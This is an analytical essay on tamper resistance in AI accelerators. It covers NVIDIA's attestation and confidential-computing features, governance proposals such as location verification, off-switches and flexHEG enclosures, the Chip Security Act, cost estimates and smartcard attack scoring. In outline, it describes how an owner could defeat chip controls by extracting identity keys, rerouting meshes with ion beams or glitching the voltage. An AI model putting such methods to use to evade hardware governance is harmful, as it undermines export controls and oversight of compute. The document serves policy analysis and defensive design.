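NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs check their own firmware, prove their identity with a key burned in at the factory and can encrypt the data that enters and leaves them. The company's security papers describe these features in some detail but mention no shield mesh or tamper sensor. They also exclude the more serious physical attacks from what the chips are meant to withstand.

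### Keys, firmware and attestation

Each NVIDIA H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, has its own pair of cryptographic keys. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA keeps the public key, burns the private key into fuses on the chip and destroys all other copies of it during manufacture. When the GPU starts, its root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware, accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Hardware then blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset. A later version of the paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes the same arrangement for the newer Blackwell generation.

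The keys let a customer check a GPU from a distance, which engineers call attestation. On the H100 it works roughly like this:

1. The customer's software sends the GPU a fresh random number of at least 128 bits.
2. The GPU puts the number into a report with measurements of its firmware and configuration, and signs the report with an attestation key that it generates at each full reset.
3. The key in the fuses vouches for the attestation key, and a chain of certificates links the fused key to NVIDIA.
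4. NVIDIA's online service checks the signatures, looks for revoked certificates and compares the measurements with the known good values for that GPU model and driver.

The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report. But the chip takes the measurements itself, and cutting or adding a wire with an ion beam would probably not change them. An attacker who learns the fused key can also sign reports for a chip that doesn't exist. NVIDIA can revoke the key's certificate, but only after it finds out that the key has leaked. The chip apparently uses the identity key at every full reset, and an attacker who owns the GPU can reset it as often as he likes.

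NVIDIA has added protection with each generation:

| GPU generation | What NVIDIA added |
|---|---|
| V100 | A check that nobody has altered the firmware |
| T4 | Encrypted firmware, which is harder to search for flaws |
| Ampere | A separate microcontroller that also checks the firmware |
| Hopper | Attested and encrypted operation, called confidential computing |
| Blackwell | Encrypted links between GPUs |

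Every row concerns firmware or data. None of the additions would detect someone opening the package.

### What the encryption covers

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer rent a GPU without trusting the company that runs the server. The easiest physical attack is to insert a recording device, of a kind engineers routinely use for debugging, into the PCIe connection between the GPU and the rest of the server. In confidential mode, NVIDIA encrypts this traffic with AES-256 and varies each message with a counter, so identical messages look different and the receiver rejects replayed ones. The GPU also disables its debugging port. Attackers re-enabled a permanently disabled debugging connection on the RP2350, so this protection depends on how well the chip resists faults.

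The encryption is off in standard mode, and the server's operator chooses the mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, but also that the traffic between eight Hopper GPUs working together is not. Only Blackwell GPUs encrypt that traffic.

It is less clear whether the GPU encrypts data in its own memory. The 2025 paper describes data arriving encrypted, then being decrypted and processed inside the GPU's protected memory. It also mentions keys for encrypting GPU memory but doesn't explain how or when the chip uses them. An H100's memory sits in the same package as its processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap the wires between them.

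The GPU destroys its session keys when the customer's virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. When the operator switches the mode, the GPU locks and wipes its memory, partly to stop anyone recovering data from the previous session. This is similar to zeroisation, except that it follows ordinary events rather than the detection of an intruder.

### What NVIDIA's threat model excludes

A threat model lists the attacks a product should and shouldn't be expected to withstand. NVIDIA's includes software attacks and "basic physical attacks" but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". The wording was the same in 2023 and 2025.

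The papers don't define the boundary between basic and sophisticated attacks. Their only example of a basic attack is a recording device on a connection such as PCIe or the server's memory bus. Probing with an ion beam and aiming a laser through the back of the chip are presumably sophisticated. A voltage glitch is harder to classify. It takes fairly cheap equipment and doesn't require opening the package, but one attacker used it to run unsigned software on the RP2350. A customer can't tell from the papers whether NVIDIA expects its GPUs to resist voltage glitches.

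For Rubin, the 2026 generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across a whole rack of GPUs at close to normal speed. Because it is a product page rather than a threat model, it doesn't establish whether the boundary has moved. AMD and Google design their own accelerators, so we can't infer their exclusions from NVIDIA's.

NVIDIA's decision to leave out sophisticated attacks is reasonable for the customers it had in mind. A cloud company has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose, and is unlikely to attack a tenant's GPU with an ion beam. The decision is less reasonable when the protection is meant to stop the chip's owner, as with a pay-TV card or a smuggled GPU. Protection on other data-centre chips has also been weaker than it looked. In 2025, researchers with physical access undermined the attestation of server processors.

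### Is there really no mesh and no sensor?

NVIDIA's papers don't mention a shield mesh or tamper sensors. This is some evidence that its accelerators have neither, because companies with a good mesh tend to advertise it, as Infineon did with its random data. But the evidence is not conclusive, since makers of secure chips rarely publish how their sensors work.

Outside researchers haven't supplied the missing details. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the system from scattered documents and from experiments with the GPU's kernel module, the only part with public source code. For components the experiments couldn't reach, the paper offers "well-reasoned speculations". A later study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Software experiments would be unlikely to reveal a mesh anyway,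 because an intact mesh has no effect that software can detect.

| Feature | What the documents support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and fused identity key | NVIDIA describes both | How well the circuits that use them resist faults and probing |
| Shield mesh | NVIDIA mentions none | Whether a small one covers the security circuits |
| Voltage, clock or light alarm | NVIDIA mentions none | Whether the security processor has one |
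| Temperature and power readings | GPUs take both | Whether any reading can stop the chip or erase a key |

A teardown could show whether a GPU has a shield mesh. It would involve removing the chip from its package and photographing the top metal layers, where a mesh would stand out as a pattern of fine parallel lines with no obvious function. The die photographs that enthusiasts publish usually show the transistors, seen through the silicon or after the metal has been removed, so they wouldn't show a mesh. A mesh over the whole die is unlikely because the top layers of a flip-chip processor are full of power wiring and solder connections, but a small one over the root of trust is possible.

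Sensors are harder to find, since a voltage monitor is a few transistors among billions. Accelerators do have some sensors. A server's management controller can read a GPU's temperature, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the H100 has counters that track power consumption, among other things. But these exist to manage the hardware, and nothing in NVIDIA's security papers connects them to an alarm. The papers also don't show whether the embedded security processor has its own voltage or clock monitors.

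### Why people now want chips that resist their owners

Several proposals for governing AI would use the chips themselves to check or limit what their owners do. They differ in how much they ask of the hardware:

| Proposal | What the chip does | How an owner could defeat it physically |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Answers a distant server with a signed message | Copy the identity key to a device elsewhere |
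| Licence in firmware | Stops unless someone renews its permission | Make the chip skip the check or run other firmware |
| Metering with existing counters | Reports how much it has computed | Change the counters or what reads them |
| Off-switches spread over the chip | Block essential circuits until a licence arrives | Edit a very large number of blocks |
| flexHEG | Watches the accelerator through a separate processor | Open the enclosure, or separate the two |

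The location check relies on the fused key staying inside the chip. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that whatever signed it is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but he can't make it arrive early. If he extracts the key, however, he can put it in an ordinary computer near the server, which will pass the check while the GPU runs on another continent. One successful attack per chip is enough, but he has to attack each chip separately because every H100 has a different key.

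In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that NVIDIA had built an optional software update that verifies a GPU's location using its confidential-computing features. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made a tool called Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* explains that the tool lets NVIDIA verify a GPU's identity and location for American government inspections, and that the company will also inspect some sites in person. In-person inspections help because they don't rely on the chip to report accurate information.

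Licensing requires more of the chip, which has to refuse to work without authorisation. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe firmware that would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Firmware is among the quickest things to change, but they note that it relies on the limited hardware security already on the device. Counting computations with the H100's existing counters would also be quick, but Ansari considers this the weakest design because the counters were built for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

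Petrie has proposed instead to scatter about 10,000 small off-switches over the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari objects that every block is physically exposed, with no single boundary to protect. But the blocks hold only public keys, so an attacker would have no secrets to steal and would have to change the blocks' behaviour. If each block took ten minutes of ion-beam time, altering all 10,000 would take about 69 days per chip. This assumes the blocks share no signal that would switch them all on at once, which a designer would have to check carefully.

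### flexHEG in outline

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the most ambitious of these ideas, are meant to let a developer prove a claim about its computing, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing the model. Petrie and Aarne wrote their report for ARIA, a British research-funding agency.

The design adds a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and checks its work against rules that approved parties can update, and a secure enclosure, which protects both the processor and the accelerator from physical tampering. The version recommended for stronger guarantees puts the processor on the path that data takes to and from the accelerator, possibly inside a modified network controller. The processor can then check what goes in and out without relying on the accelerator's internal workings.

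How much protection the enclosure must provide depends on the adversary and on whether it supports a claim about past use or a promise about future use. For claims about past use, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough that nobody could tamper with many devices without leaving evidence. A promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rules or extract a key. Ansari argues that governance should aim for evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors do. This only works if someone keeps inspecting the device, because a broken seal on a GPU that has disappeared would go unnoticed.

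According to Petrie and Aarne, building the guarantee processor into the main chip would give the best security, because signals that never leave the die are harder to alter. It would also take the longest to deploy, and they concentrate on quicker options such as the modified network controller. The enclosure could also be on the chip, although they think a larger one may still be needed to keep tools away from the chip's surface. A larger enclosure could cover the back of the chip, which a mesh leaves exposed, but it would have to let heat out.

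Nobody has built a complete system. In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering, including flexHEG, as needing research and development, the second-lowest of four grades. Petrie and Aarne hoped in 2025 for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they also estimate that changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI. That makes 2027 impossible for anything inside the chip, and a manufacturer that started at the end of 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034. Parts added to existing accelerators would be quicker to deploy, but may be easier for an attacker to detach.

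### What Congress was about to require

The main American bill on the subject is the Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025. A committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said NVIDIA's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking. He had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't comment.

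By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law but hadn't passed. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott became the last of the congressional leaders to agree to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills that would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* attributes this to unnamed sources, who said the texts had changed little. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the final text wasn't public yet, and the White House often asks for changes at this stage. A year earlier, NVIDIA's lobbying had helped remove a different chip bill from that year's defence bill.

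The most detailed public version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could include site visits, written confirmations from a trusted company and timed signals. The amendment doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or any location check that needs a physical change to the hardware. A mesh is not a location check, so the department could in principle require one, but the first rules have to use techniques that are already feasible.

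The department's rule may require companies to report signs that someone has tampered with a chip or tried to. The Senate bill, as the U.S. Congress published it, would require exporters to report this when they have credible information. But companies can only report tampering they notice, and an accelerator without a tamper-evident package may show no sign of a careful attack.

The second is a study of methods of preventing tampering with AI chips, which the department would have to carry out within two years and then every year for three years. It would have to examine what the methods cost, how they affect performance and whether they introduce new weaknesses. It would also have to estimate how much it would cost an attacker to defeat them at scale, which can't be determined from the public record on smartcards. The department could then require stronger mechanisms within two years of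 finishing an assessment. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, a requirement based on the first study could come as late as the end of 2030.

Some critics think any compulsory mechanism is itself a risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that an attacker who found a flaw in such a mechanism could locate the chips in sensitive American systems or switch them off, because the same chips are sold in the United States. This objection is strong against a remote off-switch but much weaker against a mesh, which takes no commands from outside. However, a mesh that erased a GPU's keys after a false alarm would still put the GPU out of service.

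## What would meshes and sensors add to the cost of an AI accelerator?

The study that the Chip Security Act would order has to cover what tamper protection costs. No chipmaker appears to have published a price for a mesh on an accelerator, so any estimate today rests partly on guesses. Two of the figures used here come from published work. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, counts 80 billion transistors on an H100. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 models, when 16,384 H100s had 419 interruptions in 54 days. The rest are assumptions:

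| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the chip | 80 billion | Published |
| Hardware failures | 1 per 50,000 GPU-hours | Published, from one training run |
| Die area | 814 mm² | Assumed, the size usually given for the H100 |
| Root of trust | 2 mm² | Assumed |
| Power | 1 kilowatt at 0.8 volts | Assumed |
| Cost of making one die | $300 | Assumed, from an $18,000 wafer with 60 dies |
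| Price of an accelerator | $30,000 | Assumed |
| Fleet | 100,000 chips, used for four years | Assumed |

### A mesh over the root of trust alone

The cheapest plan is to shield only the root of trust, which at 2 mm² takes up about 0.25% of the die. The silicon in that area costs about 75 cents per chip, but the manufacturer would lose less than that because the mesh lies above circuits that the chip needs anyway.

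The mesh also needs circuits to drive and check it, but Secure-IC's listing for its shield gives no area or price for them. The cipher-driven shield described earlier added about 400% to the size of single encryption units. An increase like that hardly matters on a chip as large as an AI accelerator. If a security block had 100,000 gates and its shield added another 400,000, the extra 1.6 million transistors would be 0.002% of an H100's total.

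A mesh over the root of trust would prevent the top metal there from carrying power. With solder bumps 150 µm apart, it would displace about 90 of the chip's 36,000 bumps. The root of trust is a small security processor that draws little power and could probably get it from the sides.

Microchip already sells a chip with a mesh over only part of it. Microchip's *Anti-tamper Mesh* describes an FPGA, a chip whose logic the buyer configures, with an active mesh over the system controller and the cryptoprocessor. Microchip claims no coverage for the rest of the chip. A cut or short in the mesh sends an alarm to the controller and to the buyer's logic, so the buyer can decide how the chip responds. An FPGA usually runs much cooler than an accelerator, so this design is a precedent for partial coverage but not for an accelerator's operating conditions.

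A small mesh suits location checks better than licence checks. A location check depends on the identity key, which can stay under the mesh. A licence check has to be able to stop the rest of the chip, so it needs a wire that leaves the protected area. An attacker could cut that wire or force its signal without touching the mesh.

### A mesh over the whole die

A mesh with 0.4 µm wires and gaps, the coarser one in the earlier bypass example, needs about 2.5 metres of wire to cover the root of trust and about a kilometre to cover the whole die.

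Sending signals through a kilometre of wire takes little power. At the capacitance that Weiner and colleagues gave for a 65-nanometre chip, sending a million random bits a second on every line would use about 13 milliwatts. The mesh also wouldn't block the cooler, which sits on the back of the chip.

The difficulty is finding room for the mesh. A one-kilowatt chip running at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes, which the thick top metal layers spread over the die. A designer could take metal away from the power wiring, add a layer, or run the mesh between the power wires, though this last option leaves those wires unmonitored.

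Taking metal from the power wiring reduces performance. If the top layers normally lose 10 millivolts and the mesh takes half their metal, the loss doubles, and the extra 10 millivolts turn 12.5 watts into heat. That costs only about $9 a year in electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. But if the chip has a fixed power limit, it has 1.25% less power for computing, which could be worth up to $375 on a $30,000 chip.

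Adding a layer looks cheaper, since each die would cost $6 more if the layer raised the cost of a wafer by 2%. The mesh would still need an opening at each of the 36,000 bumps to let power through. If each opening were 40 µm across, they would take up about 6% of the mesh. An attacker could drill down through the power metal in one of them, since neighbouring bumps can probably supply the lost current.

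Manufacturing defects could cost much more than the layer. A single break in the mesh would set off a new chip's alarm when the manufacturer first tested it. With one defect per 10 kilometres of wire, about 10% of whole-die meshes would fail, compared with 0.025% of meshes covering only the root of trust. Replacing the failed whole-die chips would cost about $33 per good chip. If the manufacturer can sell every chip it makes, lost sales would come to more than $3,000 per good chip. At one defect per 100 kilometres, both costs would fall to about a tenth.

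GPU makers often salvage a chip with a defective core by switching off that core. They could also switch off the check on a broken mesh line, but this would leave a wider gap, where a hole would have to be 2 µm wide instead of 1.2 µm to sever a checked wire. It would also give the chip a setting for ignoring mesh lines, which an attacker could try to change.

Even a complete mesh covers only the die, not the wires to the memory stacks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the 3 terabytes a second that an H100 exchanges with its memory would take about 11% of the chip's computing power, although dedicated circuits might reduce this.

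### Design, testing and delay

Engineers cost more than silicon. If 20 of them worked on the mesh and sensors for two years at $400,000 a year each, the work would cost $16 million. A test chip and a round of corrections might cost another $20 million. The $36 million total comes to $36 per chip over a million accelerators, or $360 per chip (1.2% of the price) over 100,000. The cost per chip would therefore be much higher for a company that designs chips in small numbers than for NVIDIA.

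Sensors need little area but a lot of testing. An accelerator changes its clock speed and voltage as its workload changes, and its supply voltage dips when thousands of circuits start at once. The RP2350's detectors missed a glitch partly because they were calibrated for a different clock speed. A careful manufacturer would calibrate every chip at several speeds and voltages. If this took 30 seconds on a tester that costs $500 an hour, it would add about $4 per chip.

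*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that much of the hardware security literature concerns low-power smartcards and microcontrollers. An AI processor draws hundreds of watts and combines several chips in one package. The paper recommends testing existing protections under these conditions, and suggests FPGAs as a substitute if the chip designers won't cooperate. It also says protection could plausibly add only a small percentage to the cost of such expensive chips, which fits the figures for a small mesh.

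Delaying the accelerator's launch could cost more than all of this work. An accelerator that sells a million units a year at $30,000 brings in about $580 million a week. If the shield delayed the launch by one week, it would postpone sixteen times as much revenue as the company had spent on the design. Most of that money would arrive eventually, but a competitor might take some of it.

### False alarms across a hundred thousand chips

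False alarms can cost more than the mesh itself. Suppose each chip raises one false alarm per million hours, or one in 114 years. A fleet of 100,000 chips runs for 876 million hours a year, so it would have about 876 false alarms a year. What these cost depends on the response:

| Response | Cost of 876 false alarms a year |
|---|---|
| Reset, with the fleet split into training runs of 16,384 chips | 0.27% of computing time |
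| Reset, with one training run on all 100,000 chips | 1.7% of computing time |
| Erase the identity key | 876 chips that can't prove their identity until someone gives them new keys |
| Destroy the chip | $26 million, or 0.9% of the fleet's price |

The first two rows assume that each reset stops the whole run for ten minutes. Operators already deal with such interruptions. At the Llama 3 failure rate, the same fleet would have about 17,500 hardware failures a year, so the resets would add only 5% more interruptions.

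If a chip's key is erased, the manufacturer would need a way to give the chip a new identity, and an attacker could try to use the same procedure on a tampered chip. Sending chips back to the manufacturer would be safer but slower.

Some flexHEG proposals go further. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a response that erases all secrets and can optionally blow many tiny fuses to disable the accelerator permanently. With that option, one false alarm per million accelerator-hours would destroy about 3.5% of the fleet over four years.

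To keep the losses to 0.1% of chips a year, the rate would have to fall to one false alarm in 1,000 years of operation per chip. Proving that before launch would also take a lot of testing. Even with no alarms, the maker would need to test for about three times that interval, or 26 million chip-hours, to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the target. This would take 10,000 chips 110 days. The chips could do useful work during the test, provided alarms are recorded but trigger no response.

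These averages assume that false alarms happen independently, but a power dip or cooling failure affects a whole building at once. If it set off the sensors on 1% of the fleet, it would destroy 1,000 chips in one afternoon, more than independent alarms would destroy in a year. A designer might therefore let a mesh alarm destroy the chip, since a power dip doesn't cut wires, and let a voltage alarm only reset it.

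### Sealing the server instead

A sensing enclosure puts the tamper protection around the circuit board, the server or the whole rack, so the chip itself doesn't have to change. A 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, lists the main parts:

- an active mesh in the walls, or a radio that detects changes in how signals reflect inside
- a mechanism that permanently disables the chip, such as a thin layer of reactive material
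- a power source that works during shipping and power cuts

The memo also suggests a fail-safe that disables the chip when its power source runs out. This stops an attacker from getting past the sensors by waiting for the battery to die, but a dead battery would then destroy a working accelerator. If the sensors drew 100 microamperes, a 2.6 ampere-hour lithium cell would last about three years, less than the four years assumed for the fleet.

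An enclosure can work without the battery by deriving a key from the electrical properties of its own walls. Cutting into the walls changes those properties, so the chip can no longer derive the key. According to Petrie and Aarne, the measurement might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. If the key only unlocks firmware that is the same on every chip, one leaked copy of the firmware could unlock them all.

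Enclosures of this type have protected cryptographic devices for decades. In their 2025 report, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such products. An AI accelerator produces much more heat than these devices. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) gives about 120 to 140 kilowatts per rack for NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300, with mandatory liquid cooling.

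Liquid cooling probably makes the enclosure easier to build because it needs smaller openings. Removing 130 kilowatts from a rack with water that warms by 10 °C would take about 3 litres a second. At 2 metres a second, that flow would need supply and return pipes each about 4.5 centimetres wide. An air-cooled server that draws 10 kilowatts would need air openings of roughly 0.11 square metres, about 33 centimetres on each side. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these openings with metal foam that blocks any straight path inside. With liquid cooling, a heat exchanger at the wall could pass the heat through without letting the coolant in or out.

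Data also has to cross the enclosure's boundary. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) names cooling and fast connections between chips as obstacles to enclosures, and calls compatibility at an affordable price an outstanding challenge. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between GPUs would use about 3% of computing power, and encrypting the slower PCIe connection about 0.5%. A larger enclosure keeps more of the traffic inside, so one around a whole rack may need only PCIe encryption.

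A larger enclosure also contains more parts that can fail. Assume that one hardware failure in ten requires someone to open the enclosure, while a restart fixes the others:

| Chips in one enclosure | Time between failures | Repairs needed in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 years | 0.07 |
| 8 | 260 days | 0.6 |
| 72 | 29 days | 5 |

Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that stays sealed. A rack of 72 chips would then lose about five chips over four years, reducing its capacity by an average of 3.5% over that period. To be 95% sure of having 72 working chips at the end, the operator would need about nine spares at the start, or 12.5% more chips. Spares help only if the software can route work around a failed chip. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in NVIDIA's 72-chip racks than in the grid that connects Google's accelerators.

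No price for a complete enclosure appears to be public. If its cost were limited to 1% of chip cost, the budget would be $2,400 for an eight-chip server and about $21,600 for a 72-chip rack. Each budget would have to cover the mesh, electronics, battery, cooling parts and assembly.

The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h writes that the product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips" but gives no test results. A stronger version would be a sealed module that stores a model's weights and does all the computing with them inside. This was still a proposal when *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranked it eighth in importance on its research agenda.

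MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, has proposed a cheaper enclosure to stop secret signals from leaving a data centre. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes sheet-metal walls around groups of eight racks, with maintenance doors, radio jammers and sensors. The author estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the cluster. Guards and inspectors would cost extra. Because the enclosure is meant to block signals, the design relies on surprise inspections to find altered hardware.

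Inspections can be cheap when the owner has a lot to lose from being caught. MIRI gives the chance of finding at least one altered device as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of devices altered and n is the number checked. If 1% of an owner's 100,000 chips were altered, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even if the checks destroyed all 300 chips, the loss would be $9 million, or 0.3% of the fleet's price. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they check, which is doubtful if the change was made carefully with an ion beam.

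### Thousands of small locks

Petrie's distributed off-switches rely on numbers instead of a shield. Each block controls a small but necessary job, such as sending data packets left or right, and keeps its own allowance of operations:

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever issues the licences.
3. The issuer returns a signed licence for that number.
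4. The block checks the signature and raises the allowance by a fixed amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

The circuit that checks the signature makes up most of the block. Petrie uses a published design with about 9,000 gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand blocks take up 0.5% of an H100. At $300 per die, that area is worth $1.50, twice the upper limit for the small mesh.

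The blocks also affect manufacturing less than a whole-die mesh would. They occupy about 4 mm², so at an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 0.4% of chips would have a defect in a block. If that block controls only one core, the maker can switch off the core as it would for any other defect. The designers still have to check that no useful path through the chip avoids the blocks.

Running the system takes more effort than building it. Petrie's example of 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licences a day for each block, requires two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. A modest number of servers could probably sign them, but the issuer would have to keep its private key safe and stay reachable. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop the chips immediately. But a chip that loses power needs new licences before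 it can work again.

Petrie also suggests adding a glitch detector to each block, which would reset the block's allowance to zero when triggered. With ten thousand detectors, keeping the whole chip to one false alarm per million hours would require each detector to average no more than one per 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. A false alarm would do no permanent harm, because a new licence restores the block.

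Ansari prefers a mix of designs, with existing counters for cooperative companies in the near term and an enclosed guarantee processor where more assurance is needed. He warns that the enclosed processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has yet published how much performance a chip would lose by passing all its traffic through one.

### How much is acceptable, and how soon

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept cost increases of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% if there is high-level backing. They appear to mean the cost of the whole data centre, which also includes buildings, power and networks. Stating the cost of meshes and sensors as a share of the chip price therefore overstates the burden.

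| Protection | Extra cost as a share of chip price | Largest item |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh on the root of trust, plus sensors, for a million chips | 0.1% | Design |
| The same for 100,000 chips | 1.2% | Design |
| Mesh over the whole die, for a million chips | 0.2% to more than 10% | Failed dies |
| 10,000 off-switches, for a million chips | 0.1%, plus the cost of issuing licences | Design |
| Sealed 72-chip rack | 3.5% in lost capacity, plus the enclosure | Failed chips |
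| Destroying chips after false alarms | Another 3.5% over four years | Replacement chips |

The lower figure for the whole-die mesh optimistically assumes one defect per 100 kilometres of wire and no extra design work. The estimate for the off-switches uses the same $36 million design budget as the small mesh, although checking 10,000 blocks could easily take longer.

By these estimates, a mesh over the root of trust fits within the strictest cost limit, even on a chip with modest sales. Developers would probably adopt a sealed rack only if the law required it. Adding a destructive response to the rack raises the total to about 7%, above the 5% that Petrie and Aarne expect developers to accept under regulation. The designer could avoid most of that increase by choosing a milder response and keeping the same mesh.

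The cheap options would take years because they require a new chip. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for design and replacement add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites 18 months to 4 years of development followed by 4 years of deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

Replacement takes years because old chips keep working, and their share of total computing power falls only as companies install new ones. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and all the new chips had a mesh, the old chips would make up 10% of the total after about 3.3 years. If the stock doubled every two years, it would take about 6.6 years. O'Gara and colleagues therefore value methods that can protect chips already in use. Of the methods compared here, only enclosures and inspections can do that.

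## How much resistance would AI chip controls need?

A small mesh over the root of trust is cheap, but it is worth adding only if it makes attacks much more expensive. Skilled people have used ion beams to open shielded chips, so designers can't promise that a mesh will keep everyone out. They have to decide how much work an attack should take, and the smartcard industry has a standard way of measuring that.

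### How evaluators score an attack

Common Criteria laboratories give each smartcard attack a points total, called its attack potential. The European scoring rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has listed as the applicable version since December 2025. They closely follow the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which draws on the card industry's experience with evaluations.

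An evaluator awards points for the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, inside knowledge of the design, the number of sample chips and the equipment. The evaluator adds points if they needed special samples from the manufacturer, such as chips with some protections switched off.

The evaluator scores each of the five factors twice, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another chip. The rules assume that a different person repeats the attack by following a script written by whoever found it. The general Common Criteria method combines the two scores, according to slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure chips. Card buyers need separate scores because an attack that takes months to find may take minutes to repeat once someone has published the script.

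The two scores add up to a total for the attack. A chip whose easiest attack scores 16 to 20 points counts as resistant to attackers of Basic potential. The next levels are Enhanced-Basic (21 to 24), Moderate (25 to 30) and High (31 or more). According to Eurosmart's *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020), European rules require the High level for chips in identity documents. iTeh Standards' *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for tamper-resistant chips in products such as payment cards, covers both Moderate and High.

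### A score for rerouting a mesh

Suppose an attacker reroutes part of a mesh with an ion beam and reads a key from the bus. Tarnovsky's work on the SLE66 supplies the times, and the other entries are assumptions:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 2 months | 5 | 6 or 7 hours | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Expert | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
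| Sample chips | 10 to 29 | 1 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | High-end ion beam | 5 | High-end ion beam | 6 |
| Total | | 16 | | 13 |

The total is 29, two points short of High, so the chip would count as resistant to Moderate attackers. If a low-end ion beam were enough, the total would drop to 25. If the analysis also needed a second machine worth more than €200,000, such as a workstation for reverse-engineering chips, the total would rise to 31 and the chip would rate High. Manufacturers can challenge such entries before certification, and the certification body decides if the two sides can't agree.

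A chip's grade depends on its easiest attack, which may not involve the mesh. Thiebeauld (2015) gives a sample rating for extracting an AES key by statistical analysis, typically of the chip's power consumption. The entries add up to 26 points. On a chip where that attack worked, a mesh that raised the rating for probing to 29 points, or to 40, would not raise the grade.

The points system also fits accelerators poorly. Using 10 to 29 samples earns one point, which makes sense for smart cards that cost pennies. The same number of accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $300,000 to $870,000, more than the €200,000 at which a machine earns five points. An attacker could save money by studying broken accelerators, but would still need working ones to practise on. Equipment points are based on purchase prices, although anyone can rent an ion beam by the hour. ENISA does allow evaluators to reconsider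 a machine's category if it can be rented.

There is also no band above High, so an attack that takes one expert and two expensive machines gets the same grade as one that takes a national laboratory. Evaluators couldn't easily tell the two apart anyway, because they are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a chip and have to estimate any effort beyond that.

A server enclosure would fall under a separate ENISA (2025) document for rating attacks on "hardware devices with security boxes", a category closer to the sealed racks described earlier.

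### What FIPS 140-3 asks for

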